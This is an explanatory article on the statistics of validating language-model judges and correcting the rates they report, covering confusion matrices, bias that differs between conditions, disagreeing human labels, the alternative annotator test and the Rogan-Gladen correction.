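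J is a sensible criterion when the behaviour is common, or when nobody knows how common it will be. A team with a rough idea of the rate can do better by working out each judge's sensitivity and specificity and computing the expression above at that rate. This selects the judge whose verdicts would correlate best with human labels at that rate. The square of this correlation determines how many human labels a judge can save. Collot and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision or more false positives, and they advise looking at the confusion matrix as well.

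### Publishing the confusion matrix

If a paper reports the four counts in its confusion matrix, readers can compute any statistic in the first table and recalculate it for a different true rate. They can't recover the counts from kappa alone.

They can also see which way the judge errs. Suppose the 30 and the 2 in the example traded places, so that the judge missed 30 misaligned outputs and raised 2 false alarms. Agreement, kappa, alpha, AC1, correlation and F1 would all stay the same. But people would now find misaligned behaviour in 12% of outputs and the judge in 5%, so the judge would seriously undercount it instead of seriously overcounting it. These statistics are symmetric between the two raters, so they don't show the direction of the error, which anyone interpreting a raw rate needs to know.

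One matrix for the whole study isn't enough if the study compares models or conditions. Imagine that the 400 labelled outputs came from two models, with 200 each, and that the judge behaved differently on them:

| | Model A | Model B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Misses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| True negatives | 165 | 185 | 350 |
| Human rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
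| Judge rate | 17% | 7% | 12% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The pooled column is the matrix from the worked example, and it does not show that the judge's errors differ between the two models. People find the models equally misaligned, but the judge reports more than twice as much misalignment in model A, perhaps because A discusses dangerous topics more often when it refuses.

A real judge's J can differ this much between models. On biology questions, one of Fiedler's two judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 and 0.53 on the same two models. The confidence intervals for both differences excluded zero. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller, 0.12 and 0.03, and could have been due to chance. A pooled J for biology would have described neither model well. A low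 or unstable J is also a warning sign for the corrections discussed later.

For ratings, the equivalent of a confusion matrix is a table of human ratings against judge ratings. A report should also include the average signed error in each condition, because it shows when a judge is lenient towards one condition, which an agreement statistic can easily hide.

### Does high agreement permit tests on raw scores?

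Many researchers collect human labels for a small sample, find that the judge agrees with them at a kappa of about 0.7, and take this as grounds for running significance tests on the judge's scores for the whole dataset as if people had given them. Arawjo lists published papers in AI, language processing and human-computer interaction that do this, and uses simulations to test whether it is safe.

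Each simulated study compared groups that truly had the same average quality, so a valid test should find a difference 5% of the time. Arawjo varied how noisy the judge was and how much it favoured one group over another, then plotted the false-positive rate against the agreement a researcher would have reported. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, whether measured by quadratic-weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation. The rate returned to 5% only above 0.99 agreement. On a seven-point scale, the peak came at higher agreement, between 0.92 and 0.95. For continuous scores, the risk of a false positive rose steadily with the correlation.

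For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa did go with fewer false positives. But a judge with a kappa of 0.81, which Landis and Koch call "almost perfect", still gave a false-positive rate of about 37%. Percent agreement and AC1 were less informative than kappa. When the judge was strongly biased, the same value of either could go with almost no risk of a false finding or with near certainty of one.

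Arawjo also simulated judges that were noisy but favoured neither group. Their false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. The extra false positives therefore come from error that differs between the conditions, not from inaccuracy alone, and pooled agreement barely reflects that difference.

### How a difference in bias stays hidden

Weighted kappa is not very sensitive to a shift in the judge's ratings, because its formula includes only the square of the shift. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations adds only 0.09 to a denominator of about 2. A significance test on hundreds of outputs is far more sensitive, because its standard error shrinks as the sample grows.

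Suppose people rate 200 outputs from each of two conditions, and the two sets of ratings have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. The judge reproduces the human ratings, except that it adds 0.3 to every output from the first condition, plus some random noise. The chance of a false finding is then easy to calculate for different amounts of noise:

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Weighted kappa, both conditions pooled | Chance of a false finding |
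|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 27% |

The bias is the same in every row. Noise lowers agreement, but it also spreads out the scores, which makes the spurious difference harder to detect. Removing the noise raises agreement but also makes the test more likely to find that difference significant, so a team that improves its judge this way can end up with more false findings.

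When a judge has almost no noise, rounding its scores to whole numbers removes any bias of less than half a point. That is why the risk drops again at near-perfect agreement on five- and seven-point scales but keeps rising for continuous scores.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the share of outputs a judge marks positive can't be off by more than the share it gets wrong, but this limit is loose. If half the outputs are positive, a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to 9.5% disagreement. In the worst case, all the errors in one condition are false alarms and all the errors in the other are misses, so the judge's positive rates differ by 19 percentage points between two conditions that people would rate the same.

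If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, bias does much less harm to a comparison. The judge shrinks real differences, so some tests will miss them, but a true difference of zero stays at zero. High agreement is not evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions.

### A spurious finding from a well-validated judge

Arawjo demonstrates the problem on real essays by students learning English, from the public ELLIPSE collection. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a researcher wants to know whether students wrote better about some topics than others, but has 860 essays on four topics, too many to grade by hand. The researcher has a panel of six models from six providers score each essay and averages their scores. The models' prompts include expert-graded examples from other topics. On a separate validation set, the panel's scores correlate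 at 0.76 with human scores.

Two people then grade 30 randomly chosen responses per topic without knowing which topic each came from. Their weighted kappa with the panel is 0.66, or "substantial agreement". Reassured, the researcher compares the panel's scores across topics for all 860 responses. The scores differ significantly overall (p = 0.0002) and in three of the six pairwise comparisons. On a five-point scale, the average for "distance learning" is 0.17 points lower than for "positive attitudes" (p = 0.0003).

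Trained raters had scored every essay. Their averages for the four topics lay between 3.06 and 3.15, and the same test on their scores gives p = 0.47. The panel had overrated essays on "being busy" by 0.15 points and underrated those on "distance learning" by 0.06. It's hard to fault what the researcher did before running the tests on raw scores. A different random set of 120 labels wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the median kappa over 300 draws was 0.63. Correcting the panel's scores with the human labels removed the finding, giving p = 0.31.

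A difference in bias can also hide a real effect. In a second demonstration, with simulated data, a developer adds style rules that make a model's feedback shorter and improve it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, which almost exactly cancels the gain, so the two versions seem tied. The judge's agreement with people is still excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

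### How realistic are the simulated biases?

Arawjo concludes that researchers should never rely on tests of uncorrected judge scores, however high the agreement. The simulations support this as a precaution, but they can't show how often published findings are wrong, because that depends on how much real judges' errors differ between conditions.

The simulated biases mimic documented failures such as a preference for longer answers, but Arawjo chose their sizes: 0.03 standard deviations for a mild bias, 0.07 for a moderate one and 0.30 for a severe one. On the simulated five-point scale, these are about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.34 points. The gap between the essay judges' most and least favoured topics was 0.21 points, which lies between moderate and severe, so the severe setting seems high but not absurd. But this gap comes from one dataset, and Arawjo picked those four topics because their human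 scores were nearly equal. The result therefore shows that a spurious finding can happen, but not how often it does.

Across the main simulations with rating or continuous scores and no true difference, tests on raw scores still found a difference about 15% to 17% of the time. That average depends partly on the mix of settings, which included judges with no bias and judges with the same bias in every group. Arawjo repeated the check with real judges' scores, and the false-positive rates rose to between 57% and 97%, depending on the test. But a different judge graded each group, so any difference in leniency between judges counted as a difference between conditions. Few researchers would design a study that way, so these higher rates are best read as a worst case.

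### Wrong conclusions from model-made annotations

Much more evidence comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts such as tweets and party manifestos, then use the labels to test hypotheses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

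With the best models, the conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses, and with the smallest for about half. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Here is how the errors divide for GPT-4o, the most reliable model they tested, a very small model, and labels assigned at random:

| Source of labels | Finds a difference where human labels show none | Misses a difference that human labels show | Finds the opposite difference |
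|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels contain no information and seldom produce a false finding. Even the best model produced false findings three times as often as random labels did, which fits the pattern in Arawjo's simulations. Better models missed far fewer real differences, but the rate of false findings stayed between 26% and 33% across all 18 models. Greater accuracy apparently removed little of the error that differs between groups.

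Labelling accuracy was a poor guide to whether a conclusion would hold. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. On another, combinations with an F1 of 0.96 led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. (This F1 is averaged over the categories, weighted by their size.) For several tasks and models, conclusions were worse than if the same number of labelling errors had fallen at random, which Baumann and colleagues take as evidence that the errors are systematic. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average.

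The results also give a reason to choose the judge before looking at the comparison it will be used to make. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%. A researcher who tries several reasonable judges and keeps the one with the most interesting result will therefore usually find a significant difference, even when the human labels show none.

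The 31% figure probably overstates the harm from the models' errors alone. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it falls on the other side of p = 0.05 from the result with human labels, and that result is itself an estimate from a sample. When the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the models' false-finding rate approached 70%, but a small change in any labels could move such a result across the threshold. Errors persisted well away from the threshold, so closeness to it can't explain them all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, although the gains from size were already tapering off. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family cut the risk only from 37% to 32%.

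The test was also easier for the models because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed. They treated the remaining human labels as free of error. Judges in ordinary use have to grade ambiguous cases too.

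## What if the human labels disagree or are wrong?

In the worked example, people labelled 20 of 400 outputs misaligned, and we calculated every later figure as if those 20, and no others, were misaligned. A second team would probably have picked a slightly different set. A labeller might make a mistake, the two teams might read an unclear rule differently, or some outputs might have more than one reasonable label. These causes need different remedies, and they also affect what the true rate means.

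### Slips, unclear rules and reasonable disagreement

A slip is a mistake that the labeller would admit on a second look, such as misreading a sentence or believing a false claim. More labellers help. If three people are each right 95% of the time and slip independently, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. Adjudication takes fewer readings. Two people label everything, and a third, usually more expert, decides the cases where they differ. On 400 outputs, the two would differ about 38 times and make the same mistake about once, so the team needs about 838 readings instead of 1,200. Neither method removes mistakes that everybody makes. If no labeller knows enough medicine to spot a dangerous dose, they will all give that output the same wrong label.

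Careful people disagree when the rule doesn't make clear what to count. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where the item lacks the context needed to interpret it, from vagueness, where the concept (its example is "stereotype") is poorly defined. "Flag harmful advice", for example, does not specify whether a legal but reckless investment tip counts. If 40% of the available labellers would count it, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will flag it about 35% of the time. Taking the majority vote hides this problem. An adjudicator can fix it only by deciding what the rule means and having people relabel all the similar outputs.

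Even with a clear rule and full context, people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive or a summary is relevant. A team can keep the whole distribution of labels, but it still has to decide which number to report. Suppose five people label 100 outputs. All five flag 4 of them, two of the five flag another 10, and nobody flags the remaining 86.

| Meaning of the true rate | Value |
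|---|---|
| Share of outputs that most labellers flag | 4% |
| Average share of labellers who flag an output | 8% |
| Share of outputs that at least one labeller flags | 14% |

An adjudicator's figure would fall between 4% and 14%, depending on how they rule on the ten disputed outputs. If the flags on those ten were slips, 4% is the best answer. If they reflect reasonable disagreement, 8% is the chance that a randomly chosen labeller objects to a randomly chosen output, and 14% suits a filter that should block anything a reasonable person might object to. The judge has to be validated against the same definition that the figure uses. A judge that reproduces the majority vote perfectly will flag 4% of outputs, which is 10 points too low for the filter.

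### One answer or every acceptable answer

Even the full distribution of labels loses information if each person could give only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" format with one in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable (a "response set").

Suppose raters must label a comment either toxic or harmless, and 35% choose "toxic". If every rater finds only one label reasonable, "toxic" is acceptable to 35% of them. But the same split would occur if 5% would accept only "toxic", 35% would accept only "harmless", and 60% found both reasonable and picked one at random. In that case, "toxic" is acceptable to 65%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't be used to determine which labels raters find reasonable unless the instructions specify what to do when several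 labels seem reasonable.

When more than one answer is reasonable, people and judges may pick different ones. Validation can therefore make a judge look inaccurate even if it finds exactly the same answers reasonable as people do. It can also make a judge look accurate when it finds different answers reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They prompted each judge in both formats, ten times per item. The existing datasets contained only forced human answers, so they simulated the human response sets. To do this, they varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had estimated for the judges. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability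 ranged from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another.

They then picked the judge that scored best on each agreement measure and checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. In a toxicity example with eight judges, from an earlier version of the paper, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small was the best at reproducing the simulated human decisions, and Claude was 30% worse. On summary fluency, one forced-choice measure picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. But on one of the language-inference tasks, the usual measure picked the right judge.

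Guerdan and colleagues call such reversals common, but their main results measure how much harm a bad choice does, not how often it happens, and the 31% is a worst case. They also simulated the human response sets, using the same tie-breaking probability for every item in a task. They defined a good judge in terms of response sets, which favours the measure they recommend. Their finding that judges break ties very differently is better supported, because they collected both kinds of answer from the judges.

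The simplest remedy is to tell raters how to break ties, for example by adding a "maybe" option to use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every acceptable answer, called a response set, though this takes more effort. In the experiments, collecting both forced answers and response sets for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. A team that has only forced answers should compare the judge's distribution of answers with the human distribution instead of comparing majority labels. The best measure for comparing distributions stayed close to the response-set measure until the tie-breaking probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

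### Agreement between people as a benchmark

Researchers often ask whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, as the MT-Bench study did. This comparison is more informative than requiring a kappa of 0.8. If two labellers are each 95% accurate, make errors independently, and label a behaviour that occurs in 5% of outputs, they will agree on 90.5% of outputs but have a kappa of only 0.45, so requiring 0.8 from a judge would make no sense in that case.

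But it is easy to favour the judge in this comparison by accident. The judge in the worked example is right on 92% of outputs, so it is less accurate than these labellers. It would agree with a single labeller on only 87.8% of outputs, below the 90.5% agreement between two people. But it would agree with the majority vote of three labellers on 91.4%, because a majority vote contains fewer slips than one person's labels.

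A judge can agree with a labeller more often than the labellers agree with each other. A perfect judge would agree with each labeller 95% of the time. A judge that agrees with one of them more often than that must be repeating some of that person's mistakes.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids the unfair comparison by comparing the judge and each human annotator with the same reference. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

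1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person left out. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.)
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
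5. Repeat this for every annotator, adjust for the number of tests, and pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. This choice can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose the judge is closer to the other annotators on 8 items out of 100, the person left out is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. The judge wins with an ε of 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not with 0.1 (p = 0.09).

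They tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Within the dataset of skin-lesion photographs, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a pass on a whole dataset may not hold for the one property a study measures.

The original test suits datasets where the same people labelled the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require this. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels in these mixed sets agree with each other about as well as the labels in all-human sets. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups that used real data.

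Passing either test suggests that a judge is a tolerable substitute for one annotator, but doesn't show that the judge's raw rate is right. With ε above zero, a judge can pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers can make the test too easy by recruiting weak annotators. They advise reporting how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, using more items and an ε below 0.1.

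Rare behaviour causes a worse problem. Suppose three labellers are each 95% accurate, the true rate is 5%, and the judge never flags anything. When the left-out labeller doesn't flag an output either, the two tie. Half of that labeller's flags are false alarms, and on those the other two labellers usually agree with the judge. The judge and the left-out labeller are each closer to the others on about 4.3% of outputs, so with 100 items and an ε of 0.1 this useless judge would usually pass the test. Something similar happened on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Mistral 7B's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, but it matched or beat the left-out annotator more often than any of the other five models. Calderon and colleagues partly attribute this to the uneven spread of ratings, and offer a modified test for imbalanced labels.

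The reference labels always come from other people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always returns the majority vote gets a perfect score, even on items where the majority is wrong.

### How label errors enter the correction

Human labellers also have a sensitivity and a specificity, so the raw-rate formula applies to them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out how labellers' errors affect an audit of a model's answers. Here the true rate is the share of outputs that have the property, and the human rate is the share that labellers mark as having it.

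If 5% of outputs are misaligned and labellers are 95% accurate on both aligned and misaligned outputs, they will mark 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of outputs as misaligned. That is nearly double the true rate, and half of the outputs they mark as misaligned are fine.

Now use their labels to calibrate the judge from the worked example. If the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, the expected counts in 400 outputs are:

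| | Judge against the truth | Judge against the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs counted as misaligned | 20 | 38 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 18 | 18.6 |
| Outputs counted as fine | 380 | 362 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 30 | 29.4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The judge seems to miss half of the misaligned outputs, mostly because it correctly passes outputs that the labellers wrongly marked as misaligned. If the team corrects the judge's 12% using these error rates, it gets 9.5%. The calculation is correct, but it estimates the share of all outputs that the labellers would mark as misaligned, including their mistakes. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only make the team more certain of 9.5%.

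If the labellers' own error rates are known, Choi and colleagues show that the raw-rate formula can be turned round:

true rate = (human rate − labeller false-alarm rate) / (labeller sensitivity − labeller false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 5%. The result is sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the labellers' specificity were really 0.97 and the team assumed 0.95, it would report 2.9% when the true rate was 5%. If nobody knows the error rates, a single label per output isn't enough to determine the true rate, because a human-labelled rate of 9.5% is consistent with both a true rate of 5% with these labellers and a true rate of 9.5% with perfect ones.

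The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 400 labels, the standard error grows from 1.1 percentage points with perfect labels to 1.6, and getting back to 1.1 would take about 890 fallible labels. These figures assume the error rates are known exactly. If the team estimated them by having experts adjudicate a separate random sample of 200 outputs, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. The 200 expert verdicts alone would give a standard error of 1.5, so the team would do better to use them directly. Known error rates are most useful when they come from earlier work on the same task.

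### When people and judges make the same mistakes

If we know the human error rates, we can also work out the judge's real sensitivity and specificity. The judge flagged 48 outputs, and labellers agreed with 18.6 of those flags on average. Labellers confirm 95% of correct flags and 5% of false ones, so 18 of the flags must be correct and 30 false, which matches the true counts.

The calculation assumes that human and judge errors are independent given the truth, so among outputs that are really fine, the judge is no more likely to flag the ones that labellers got wrong. Choi and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. Their experiments use multiple-choice questions with exact answer keys and simulate the human checking.

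There are good reasons to doubt it. A fluent but false answer can fool both a person in a hurry and a language model, and a refusal that describes a danger in detail can alarm both. In the example, labellers wrongly mark 19 of the 380 fine outputs and the judge wrongly flags 30, so independence predicts an overlap of 1.5. If the overlap is larger and the judge is otherwise unchanged, the calculation credits it with catches it never made:

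| Fine outputs that both get wrong | Estimated judge sensitivity (really 90%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 104% |
| 15 | 165% |

If the estimated sensitivity is impossible, the team can at least tell that something is wrong. But an overlap of 3 would make a mediocre judge look nearly perfect, with no sign of a problem. To test for dependence, the team can have experts adjudicate a random sample and count how often the labellers and the judge make the same mistake. A sample of 400 would reveal an overlap of 15. But an overlap of 3 or more would occur about 19% of the time even if the errors were independent, so the test can't rule out a smaller dependence that would still inflate the sensitivity estimate.

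A team that only wants the true rate can avoid the assumption by correcting in two steps. It first uses the calibration set to convert the judge's verdicts into the rate the labellers would have reported, 9.5%, and then corrects that rate for the labellers' errors. Mistakes that the judge and labellers share don't bias the first step, because it uses only how often labellers mark the outputs the judge flagged and the ones it passed. The second step doesn't involve the judge. This method works when the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs being measured.

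It doesn't give the team error rates to use on another model. If the true rate rose from 5% to 20%, the judge's sensitivity measured against these labellers would rise from 49% to 76%, even though the judge and the labellers were no more accurate than before. The second step also depends on experts who aren't fooled by the same answers as everyone else. For factual claims, they should check the sources, because reading a persuasive answer may only persuade them too.

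## How can a rate be corrected with the judge's known error rates?

Once a team has human labels it trusts, it can use the judge's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true rate from the raw one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

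### Inverting the raw-rate formula

The raw judge rate equals the false-alarm rate plus J times the true rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

corrected rate = (raw judge rate + specificity − 1) / J

The judge in the worked example flagged 12.1% of the test set. Subtracting its false-alarm rate of 7.9% leaves 4.2 points, and dividing by its J of 0.82 gives a corrected rate of 5.1%.

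The correction adjusts the overall count without changing the judge's verdict on any single item, so a team that wants to know which of the 484 flags are false alarms still has to read them.

When a judge misses most positives, the correction raises the rate, sometimes by a lot. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check transaction agents, gives an illustration with a sensitivity of about 0.2. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its specificity. (The range is only a rough guide, because that sensitivity counts patterns of defects and the raw rate counts single turns.)

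The formula works only if J is above zero and the error rates hold for the test set. The calibration set can have a different share of positives from the test set, which Lee and colleagues consider an advantage when the data change. But the error rates must be weighted in the same way as the rate being corrected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates how common violations are among the items people view, so widely viewed items count for more. If the judge makes more mistakes on those items, error rates from an unweighted validation set will give the wrong correction.

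### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate inherits sampling error from three estimates: the raw rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Its variance is the sum of three terms, divided by J²:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | raw rate × (1 − raw rate) / test outputs | 12.6% |
| Specificity | (1 − corrected rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / calibration outputs labelled negative | 81.8% |
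| Sensitivity | (corrected rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / calibration outputs labelled positive | 5.6% |

In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.77 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 8.6%. The 400 human labels alone give an interval of 2.9% to 7.1%. The correction removes a bias of 7 percentage points, but the corrected rate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

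This happens because the correction doesn't use all the information in the labels. People found 20 misaligned outputs in a random sample of 400, which directly estimates the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. With a better judge or a more common behaviour, the formula can give a better estimate than the human labels alone, and Lee and colleagues work out when it does.

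Grading more outputs would hardly help, since even an unlimited test set would reduce the margin of error only from 3.5 points to 3.2. Labelling 1,520 fine outputs instead of 380 would reduce it to about 2.2. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 1.2 points.

Because the variance is divided by J², a weak judge widens the interval. If J were 0.41 instead of 0.82 and the three terms stayed the same, the variance would be four times as large and the interval twice as wide.

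The variance formula is unreliable for small samples. A perfect score on 30 fine outputs, for example, makes the specificity term zero. Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed a remedy in 2014, which Lee and colleagues adopt. For a 95% interval, it works like this:

1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the positives in the calibration set, and do the same for the negatives. A specificity of 30 out of 30 becomes 31 out of 32.
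2. Add about two flags and two passes (1.92 of each) to the test set.
3. Recalculate the corrected rate and its standard error from these counts, and shift the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the curvature of the formula.
4. Cut off any part of the interval below 0% or above 100%.

In the worked example, the adjusted sensitivity is 19/22, or 0.86, and the interval widens slightly to between 1.5% and 8.9%.

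A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled datasets, is more convenient when outputs come in clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different peer reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the judge correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. For each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers resampled 82 papers with all their pairs, drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random, and corrected the resulting rate. Resampling whole papers accounts for pairs from the same paper being alike. The method would not have helped if the judge had scored perfectly on a small calibration set, because every new draw would also have been perfect. The researchers also assumed without testing that the judge's error rates would hold for pairs of human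 reviews, which the calibration set didn't include.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulated study had 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, half of them positive, and they ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Conventional intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near 75%, where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out. The adjusted intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every true rate, but they were wider. By the variance formula, an adjusted interval in this simulation would extend about 10 percentage points either side of a true rate of 50%.

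They also tried the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The true rate was the share of comparisons in which people preferred a given model, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. They split the votes at random 100 times, using 10% for calibration and 90% as the test set:

| Model | Intervals that contained the true win rate | Average width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 19.3 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 26.2 |
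| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 25.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 26.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 17.8 |

The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. Coverage was slightly above 95%, which isn't a concern. The estimates probably varied less than the formula assumes, because the test set and the true win rate came from the same limited pool of votes. But the intervals are more than 20 points wide, which is too wide for many purposes. For example, they can't separate GPT-4, which people preferred in 85% of its comparisons, from Claude-v1, which they preferred in 79%.

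### Splitting labels between positives and negatives

A team that can influence how many positives and negatives enter its calibration set may be able to narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this:

negatives / positives ≈ (1 / raw rate − 1) × √κ

Here κ is the false-alarm rate divided by the miss rate and is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. To use the rule, the team first labels a small pilot, for instance 10 positives and 10 negatives, to estimate κ, then divides the rest of its labels accordingly. In the simulations, this produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

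For the judge in the worked example, κ is 0.79, and the rule would divide 400 labels into about 54 positives and 346 negatives. That gives a margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 for an equal split. The random draw, with 20 positives and 380 negatives, also gives 3.5 and is very slightly better. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, so that the raw rate is close to the true rate. Here the raw rate is more than twice the true rate, so the rule allocates too many labels to positives. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 23 positives, close to the 20 in the random draw.

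Extra positives would make the sensitivity much more precise, but they would do little to improve this estimate because sensitivity accounts for only 5.6% of the variance.

### When the corrected rate is impossible

The formula can give a corrected rate below 0% or above 100%. The corrected rate is negative whenever the raw rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology consultancy, labels such results "<0" or ">1" in its online calculator and describes them as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

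If a model never misbehaves, sampling error will make the corrected rate negative about half the time, and it is reasonable to report a slightly negative rate as zero. A team that plans to average over many models should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high. A very negative rate probably means that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower on the outputs being tested than on the calibration set. If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of a new test set, for instance, the corrected rate would be −6%, more than three standard errors below zero.

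In one test in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing. The formula then gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, no matter how many defects there are.

### When correcting increases the total error

The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner, which showed that the corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw rate. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and its square root is a typical size for the total error.

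In the worked example, the typical error is 7.0 points for the raw rate and 1.8 for the corrected rate, so correcting is clearly right. If 40% of outputs were misaligned, which is close to this judge's turning point of 44%, the raw rate would be off by only 1.1 points and the corrected rate, with the same number of labels, by 2.0. But a team would already have to know roughly what the true rate is to skip the correction for this reason.

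Estimating the error rates also introduces a small bias, because the formula divides by an estimate. Lee and colleagues show that for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity q, and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, this bias is smaller than the raw rate's bias once the number of labels exceeds roughly 2q / (2q − 1)². This threshold is about 3 labels if q is 0.9 and 30 if it is 0.6. The approximation is unreliable with only a handful of labels, but it suggests that the main drawback of correcting is noise.

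The same cost appeared when Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena win rates to rank the six models. They counted how often each method recovered the exact ranking from the human votes:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

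Correction helped with the first two judges, whose raw rates put the models in the wrong order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw rates nearly always put the models in the right order, and correction made the ranking much worse. This happened because each model's rate was corrected with a separate, noisy estimate of the judge's error rates. Applying the same correction to every model could not have changed the order, because the corrected rate always rises with the raw rate.

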